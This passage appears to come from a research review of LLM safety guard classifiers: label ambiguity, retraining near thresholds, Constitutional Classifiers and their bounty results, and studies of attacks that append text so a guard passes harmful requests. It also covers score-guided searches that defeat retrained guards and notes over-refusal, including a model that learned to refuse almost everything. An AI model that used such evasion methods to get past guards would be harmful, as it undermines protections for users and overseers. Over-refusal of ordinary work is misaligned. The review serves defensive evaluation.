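| WildGuardTest | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| Aegis test set | 84.8 | 82.9 |

Each version is about seven points better on some tests and seven points worse on others. This suggests that the boundary between safe and harmful content differs from test to test, and that a guard with only two labels can match some tests only by doing worse on others.

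Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, labels text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". To find controversial examples, its developers trained stricter models on data weighted towards harmful texts and more lenient models on data weighted towards harmless ones. They then applied both to examples outside the models' training data and assigned the label "controversial" where the results differed. This lets the guard train on borderline examples without having to treat them as safe or unsafe. But disagreement between models mainly identifies examples near the decision threshold, which aren't always the ambiguous ones.

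Even with a third label, someone has to decide what happens to the text. A platform can send it to a human reviewer, who may be able to see the rest of the conversation. If 0.5% of a million daily posts get the third label, reviewers would have to make 5,000 decisions a day. A chatbot usually can't keep its user waiting for a reviewer's decision. Two reviewers applying the same vague policy may also reach opposite decisions, and training on those decisions brings back the original problem.

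When the disagreement is about the rule, the best first step is therefore to clarify the policy. OpenAI's policy settles the example above by allowing people to quote hateful speech in order to comment on it. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions on doubtful cases and disagreements between annotators and auditors, then added examples and definitions to the instructions. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to flag suspect labels in the other half. If auditors found wrong labels in more than 30% of a sample of the flagged examples, the team had all the flagged examples relabelled.

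Clear rules make labels more consistent, but people can still disagree with the rules. A game might allow slurs that a workplace chatbot should block. Operators can put their own policy in the guard's instructions, which lets them change what it blocks without retraining it. On CoSA, a test with policies for different settings, Sreedhar and colleagues found that a guard trained to reason scored 0.882, compared with 0.818 for an otherwise similar guard without reasoning. This is stronger evidence for reasoning than the results on standard safety tests.

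Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, train a guard model to represent the most plausible safe and unsafe interpretations of an ambiguous prompt, then compare them. The version trained on the WildGuardMix dataset scores 88.9 on that dataset's test, while the version trained on another dataset, ToxicChat, scores 73.8 on the same test. Some of this gap comes from differences in the kinds of text, but the source of the labels probably matters too.

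### Label noise and scores at the extremes

Na also tested how well a small guard model copes with wrong labels. LeanGuard has 395 million parameters and gives its verdict directly, without writing any reasoning. Na flipped a share of the training labels at random and compared it with a smaller model, T5:

| Labels flipped | LeanGuard, F1 | T5, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
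| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost only 2.5 points with 30% of its training labels flipped at random. But Na trained it on every example, and wrong labels matter more when a guard trains mainly on errors and examples near the threshold. Random flips are also easier to handle than the mistakes people make, as the spam experiments showed. Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the flipped labels, so the test doesn't show that LeanGuard tolerates them better than a reasoning guard would.

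The comparison at a low false positive rate is more relevant to a deployed system. When Na set each guard's threshold so that it blocked 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes this to scores that cluster near 0 and 1.

Clustered scores limit the operator's choice of threshold. Suppose a guard gives the same score, 0.999, to 600 of 1,000 harmful texts and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones. The operator can't block the 600 without also blocking the 30, a false positive rate of 3%. To get down to 1%, the guard would have to rank those 630 texts, which it can't do with identical scores. Rescaling can improve the scores' calibration, but it can't separate tied texts. Clustering also leaves few texts near the threshold for reviewers to label.

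The scoring method may explain part of the gap. Na used the probability that the reasoning guard assigned to the word "harmful" in its verdict. The guard writes its argument before the verdict, so this probability will tend to be close to 0 or 1. The share of "harmful" verdicts over many runs might rank texts better, although it would take far more computation. When Na ran the guard repeatedly and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5% of texts, so this share would also often be close to 0 or 1.

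GuardReasoner's second stage could plausibly make scores more extreme, because it widens the gap between right and wrong answers on doubtful examples. Na's comparison is not evidence that training on these examples caused the clustering, because the two guards also differ in size, design and use of reasoning.

### Moving the generator away from the threshold

When a guard screens the output of a chatbot, the developer can also retrain the chatbot. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that the common practice of training it to avoid being blocked has a predictable drawback. It encourages answers that score just below the threshold, where the guard is least reliable. Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards answers whose scores are far from the threshold on either side:

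$$R = u + |t-0.5|,$$

where $u$ is the output of a model that rates helpfulness and $t$ is the guard's score.

A clearly harmful answer could earn a reward because it is easy to block, so it does less damage than one the guard might misjudge. Suppose that the scores are calibrated and that passing a harmful answer and blocking a harmless one each count as a loss of 1. Passing an answer with score $t$ then has an expected loss of $t$, and blocking it has an expected loss of $1-t$. The smaller of the two is 0.5 at the threshold but only 0.1 at a score of 0.1 or 0.9.

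Ball and Haupt trained four chatbots on 7,880 prompts, including ordinary requests, harmful questions and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. GPT-4.1 then rated the answers that users would see after the guard had screened them:

| Chatbot | Harmfulness, before / after | Change in helpfulness | Jailbreak answers scoring outside 0.1 to 0.9, before / after |
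|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 / 0.17 | +0.13 | 80% / 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 / 0.04 | +0.03 | 87% / 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 / 0.04 | +0.03 | 93% / 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 / 0.03 | −0.05 | 92% / 100% |

Harmfulness fell for every chatbot. The changes in helpfulness were statistically significant only for the smallest Qwen model and for Gemma. Most answers were already far from the threshold before training, so removing borderline answers can't explain all of the improvement. The training may also have made the chatbots refuse more jailbreaks. Without the helpfulness term, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything.

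Another version rewarded clearly harmful answers to harmful prompts and clearly safe answers to other prompts. It made three of the four chatbots more harmful, because they refused less often and the guard missed some of their harmful answers.

Boundary Guidance inherits the guard's errors. If the guard gives a dangerous answer a score of 0.02, the second part of the reward is 0.48, almost the maximum, so training could make such answers more common. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk. The method would also leave fewer near-threshold answers for reviewers to find, and most of the remaining errors would be ones the guard makes with high confidence. It doesn't help with prompts and posts that people write or settle what the policy should allow. A chatbot may simply learn to avoid the ambiguous parts of a question.

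### Damage from harmless training data

Retraining can also make a guard forget what it already knew. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca collection, which contain no attacks. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that indicate a refusal:

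| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Unclear outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 75% |

The test that showed Granite Guardian's collapse measures refusals poorly, because guard models normally output a verdict such as "unsafe", which a search for refusals may not recognise. Llama Guard 3 refused only 5% of the prompts before the fine-tuning and more afterwards. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also trains a model to answer instructions rather than classify them. A company that fine-tuned its guard on correctly labelled harmless messages might see much less damage.

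The measured distance between Granite Guardian's average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts also fell to exactly zero. Because this happened after fewer than 200 training updates, it could be a technical failure in that run rather than ordinary forgetting.

The evidence on WildGuard is somewhat stronger. Fine-tuning raised the share of successful attacks from 9.2% to 17.1% on four collections of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. When Hossain and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the internal features that separate harmful from harmless prompts, the share fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning.

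Retraining only on examples near the threshold could cause similar forgetting, since the new data would contain no obvious cases. Sreedhar and colleagues kept the full original training set when they added difficult examples, and GuardReasoner's second stage included some of the first stage's training. A team can check for this forgetting by testing the guard on plainly harmful and plainly harmless texts before and after retraining.

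## Adaptive attackers and retrained guard models, 2025 and 2026

Near-threshold sampling finds more mistakes when more traffic scores near the threshold. This suits ordinary traffic, where a classifier's mistakes tend to have uncertain scores. But an attacker looks for harmful texts that score as safe, so a successful attack may never come near the threshold. Developers of guard models have therefore started to generate attacks and train on them. In published tests, this training worked very well against attacks that resembled the training data, but much less well against attacks found by a new search.

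### Attacks that score as safe

Suppose a well-calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.5 screens a million messages a day. It scores 2,000 of them between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rest at about 0.001. The classifier is wrong about 45% of the time in the 0.4 to 0.6 range, so reviewers who label those 2,000 messages find about 900 errors. If they labelled 2,000 messages at random, they would find about four.

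If an attacker disguises harmful messages so that they score only 0.1% and sends 100 of them a day, all 100 get through. The share of messages at that score that are harmful rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%, so the classifier still looks well calibrated even though it is wrong about every message the attacker sends.

If every disguised message scores exactly 0.1%, reviewers who label only the band will never see one. In practice the scores would vary. If their log odds followed a normal distribution centred on −6.9 (a score of 0.1%) with a standard deviation of 2, only about one disguised message in 2,200 would land in the band, and reviewers would see one about every 22 days. If they labelled 2,000 random messages a day instead, they would see one about every five days but miss nearly all of the 900 ordinary errors.

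Some attackers end up near the threshold. A spammer for whom every change takes effort stops as soon as the message gets through, which leaves it just past the threshold. Someone who uses the live service to search for a message that gets through may leave failed attempts near the threshold, but an attacker who searches on a private copy of the classifier leaves no failed attempts on the service. The blatant injury that Redwood's classifier missed was close to the threshold only because the team had set the threshold so low.

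### Writing the training data from a list of rules

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, developed guards that learn mostly from generated text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the procedure:

1. The developers write a "constitution", which lists harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes producing restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining school chemistry.
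2. A language model without safety training writes questions on all these topics and answers to them. Another model filters out refusals.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase the texts and add known jailbreaks.
4. For some versions, a model also invents new attacks from descriptions of known ones.
5. The developers train one classifier on prompts and another on answers, adding a pool of harmless texts to both. The answer classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off if the score crosses the threshold.

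Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of dangerous questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten target questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for a usable product.

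A later version used a longer harmless list, more training data and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. On an automated test that included jailbreak techniques kept out of training, the chatbot blocked over 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. That test used a fixed collection of attacks. The red-teaming result, in which people spent thousands of hours attacking the system, comes from the earlier version that refused 44% of traffic. The average increase in refusals was small, but some users would be affected much more, because the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

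Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers without the text generated from the harmless list, keeping only the general pool of harmless texts. They report that including the generated text improved robustness by over 40%. Robustness appears to mean the share of jailbreak attempts that the classifiers detect while keeping false positives below a fixed limit. They don't specify whether the 40% is relative or in percentage points, so a 40% improvement on a detection rate of 50%, for instance, could mean 70% or 90%.

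Training on harmless examples helps a guard catch attacks because the operator has to keep false positives under a limit. Suppose a guard gives harmless chemistry questions scores of up to 0.6. The operator then has to set the threshold above 0.6, and an attack that scores 0.4 gets through. If training lowers the harmless questions' scores to at most 0.2, the operator can lower the threshold to 0.3 and block the attack.

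Besides near-topic text, the harmless list covered unrelated harmless topics, such as gardening, and harmful topics the guard was not meant to catch, such as making fake IDs. Removing any of these three groups made both classifiers worse, and the group that mattered most differed between the two.

Training examples can also be too close to the line between harmful and harmless. Sharma and colleagues left the automatically invented attacks out of the later version because, in preliminary experiments, the accompanying, supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful topics and made the training data noisier. Many of them may have been borderline cases with unreliable labels. Nobody selected the examples by score, so the experiment supports training on near-topic text more than thick-threshold training.

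### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on the original design and three replacements for it. The original evaluated answers without the prompt, which some attackers exploited. The replacements evaluate the prompt and answer together. The final system first runs a classifier that uses very little compute and takes the chatbot's internal activations as input. This classifier passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger guard, and the final score combines the two.

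Red-teamers again tried to find universal jailbreaks, this time with eight target questions. An attack counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
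| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

These are developers' results on their own product, but the test was demanding. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to jailbreak the final system, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic.

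The improvement in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The attempts also aren't independent, and the team changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their rebuilt version of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop can't be due to the new architecture.

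Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether testers find a universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on who they are and how long they look.

The developers suggest further reducing false positives by generating data to teach "the intended decision boundary." That would come close to deliberate training near the threshold, but they propose it as future work and report no results.

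### Training on one attack and testing on others

Two other studies retrained a guard on particular attacks and checked whether the benefit carried over to different ones. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, built a guard for financial, medical and legal questions, then retrained it with 270 jailbreak prompts added to the training data. These prompts made up less than 0.5% of the data and all came from a single attack method. They tested this version, ExpGuard+, on that method and three held-out ones.

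Before retraining, the guard was only marginally better than the older WildGuard at detecting jailbreaks in its specialist fields. Choi and colleagues report that the retrained version, ExpGuard+, significantly outperformed every guard they compared it with. The gain is encouraging for such a small addition, but the comparison counts only detected attacks, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. The program that generated the attacks also targeted a separate chatbot rather than ExpGuard+, so the test shows transfer to new methods but provides little evidence of how the retrained guard would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

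*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) studies attacks that leave a harmful request readable but add text that makes the guard pass it. Most of the experiments use Shieldstral, a guard model from Mistral AI.

The retraining data contained 5,000 harmful and harmless texts, each in its original form and in two altered versions. Another 1,250 examples were harmless texts with unusual formatting. Instead of labelling each text 0 or 1, Kanwat trained the guard towards the score

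$$\text{target}(c)=\max\Bigl(f_0(c),\;\max_{s} f_0(s)\Bigr),$$

where $f_0$ is the original guard's score, $c$ is the whole text, and $s$ stands for each of its parts. If a request scores 0.99 alone, the added text 0.01 and the combination 0.02, the target is 0.99. The guard thus learns to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part.

Kanwat also tried plain adversarial training with 0/1 labels, but only in an easier setting, where each kind of attack used the same added sentences in training and testing. The ranges cover two training runs:

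| Measure | Original guard | Trained on highest-scoring part | Plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks missed, new sentences | 75.0% | 0.8–1.6% | not run |
| Held-out attacks missed, fixed sentences | 85.1% | 1.2–2.0% | 0.9–1.1% |
| Harmful texts caught without an attack | 47.1% | 46.4–46.7% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 5.9% | 5.2–5.3% | 12.6–14.9% |
| AUC | 0.810 | 0.802–0.803 | 0.921–0.925 |

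The attack figures count only texts that the guard flags without an attack. Since the original guard misses more than half of harmful texts even then, it would catch roughly 12 in 100 harmful texts under attack, and the retrained guard would catch about 46. Retraining therefore restored nearly all of the guard's modest ability to detect harm.

Plain adversarial training did about as well against the attacks. It flagged more than twice as many harmless texts, but it also caught far more harmful ones and had a much higher AUC, so the extra false positives don't make it a worse classifier. With a higher threshold, it might have flagged only 5% of harmless texts and still caught more harmful ones than the other guards, but we can't check this because Kanwat kept no scores for individual texts. The clearer objection to plain training is how it performed when the harm was in a different part of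 the text.

### Learning the harm or the attack's form

Redwood suspected that its injury classifier had learned to recognise odd wording. Choi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in some older guards, which detected specialist harmful prompts more often after a jailbreak method disguised them. They suggest that these guards missed the harm in the original wording but responded to the strange format of the attack.

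Putting harmless text into the attack's format tests whether a retrained guard is just detecting the format. Kanwat's retrained Shieldstral flagged 0.7% of such texts, up from 0.2% before training, while a simple format detector flagged 87.5%. Shieldstral evidently hadn't just learned to flag the format. When Kanwat gave Llama Guard 3 the same kind of training, the share of held-out attacks it missed fell from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the share of harmless texts it flagged in this test rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. Some of that guard's apparent robustness probably came from recognising the format.

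A guard can also make the opposite mistake and learn to ignore whatever an attacker adds. To test for this, Kanwat put the harmful content in the added text and left the rest harmless. With the fixed sentences, the guard trained on the highest-scoring part flagged all of these texts, while the plainly trained guard flagged only 8.0–8.6%. Kanwat also trained a guard to give each attacked text the score of its original part alone. This guard did almost as well as the main method on the main test, missing only 2.1% of held-out attacks, but it had learned to ignore the added text and flagged just 0.8% of texts with harm there.

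### Searching again after retraining

Kanwat then tested the retrained guard against a program that tried variations of the attack and kept those that lowered the guard's score, with at most 300 guard calls per text. The program got 47 of 50 harmful texts past the retrained guard and all 50 past the original. Trying every attack form in the study's catalogue without using the score succeeded on only four texts.

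The two searches also differed in the text they could add. Every success of the score-guided search used one of 500 ordinary user prompts that the catalogue search didn't have. In 34 of the 47 successes, the score-guided search also chose an arrangement of the text that appeared in less than 2% of the attacked training examples. The catalogue search tried that arrangement too, so the arrangement alone can't explain the difference in results. The main held-out test included neither these prompts nor this arrangement, so its low miss rate is little evidence of how often the classifier misses attacks that use them.

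For 26 of the 47 texts, the program could also succeed by adding ordinary harmless text with none of the attack's formatting. Retraining on this attack had not fixed the more general weakness that unrelated text can lower the guard's score for a harmful request.

This attacker could see exact scores, which a hosted service may hide, but anyone can download an open guard model and run such a search privately. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an automated search had also got past deployed classifiers, including Anthropic's.

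Developers can train on attacks that such searches discover. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak that government testers found with an automated system and that the company was using to improve its safeguards. This is a statement of intent and does not measure what retraining achieves.

The evidence in Sharma and colleagues' paper is mixed. Automatically generated attacks improved the prototype classifiers, but low-quality ones may make a classifier worse. In preliminary experiments, fine-tuning chatbots on successful attacks in one setting, such as ordinary text, didn't reliably protect them in another, such as code. Training on a discovered attack will probably stop close copies of it, as it did for spam filters, but that doesn't show how much harder the next attack will be to find.

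### What a fair test needs

Testers have to run new attacks against the retrained guard, because replaying the attacks that beat the old guard shows only that the new one has learned those attacks. The attacker should know how the developers retrained the guard and be free to change methods, since GAIRAT's lead over standard adversarial training disappeared after a small change to the attack.

Testers should also state the attacker's budget, in guard calls or hours of work, and report success at several budgets. Kanwat's search with ordinary harmless text shows why:

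| Guard calls per text | Harmful texts past original guard | Harmful texts past retrained guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 6% |
| Up to 300 | 70% | 52% |

When the attacker had a single attempt, the retrained guard let through about a fifth as many texts as the original. After 300 calls, it let through about three quarters as many. The first figure roughly fits an operator who bans accounts after a few blocked messages, and the second fits one whose guard is available for download. If both guards eventually fail on nearly every text, the number of calls needed to get a text past each one is more informative than the attacker's final success rate.

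Held-out attacks are still worth including because they are easy to run and repeat. Testers should keep entire attack methods out of the training data and vary everything an attacker could, including how the text is arranged. They should also add harmless texts in the attack's format and harmful texts in unexpected places, to catch guards that have learned to detect the format instead of the harmful content.

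Finally, testers should compare the guards at the same false positive rate, because retraining shifts their scores. They can set each guard's threshold so that it blocks, say, 0.1% of a separate set of ordinary messages, and keep that threshold fixed during the attack. Cunningham and colleagues did this for their first two systems, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. Testers should separately report the false positive rate on harmless texts close to the forbidden topic, because a guard that blocks 0.1% of ordinary messages can still block a quarter of a chemist's questions.
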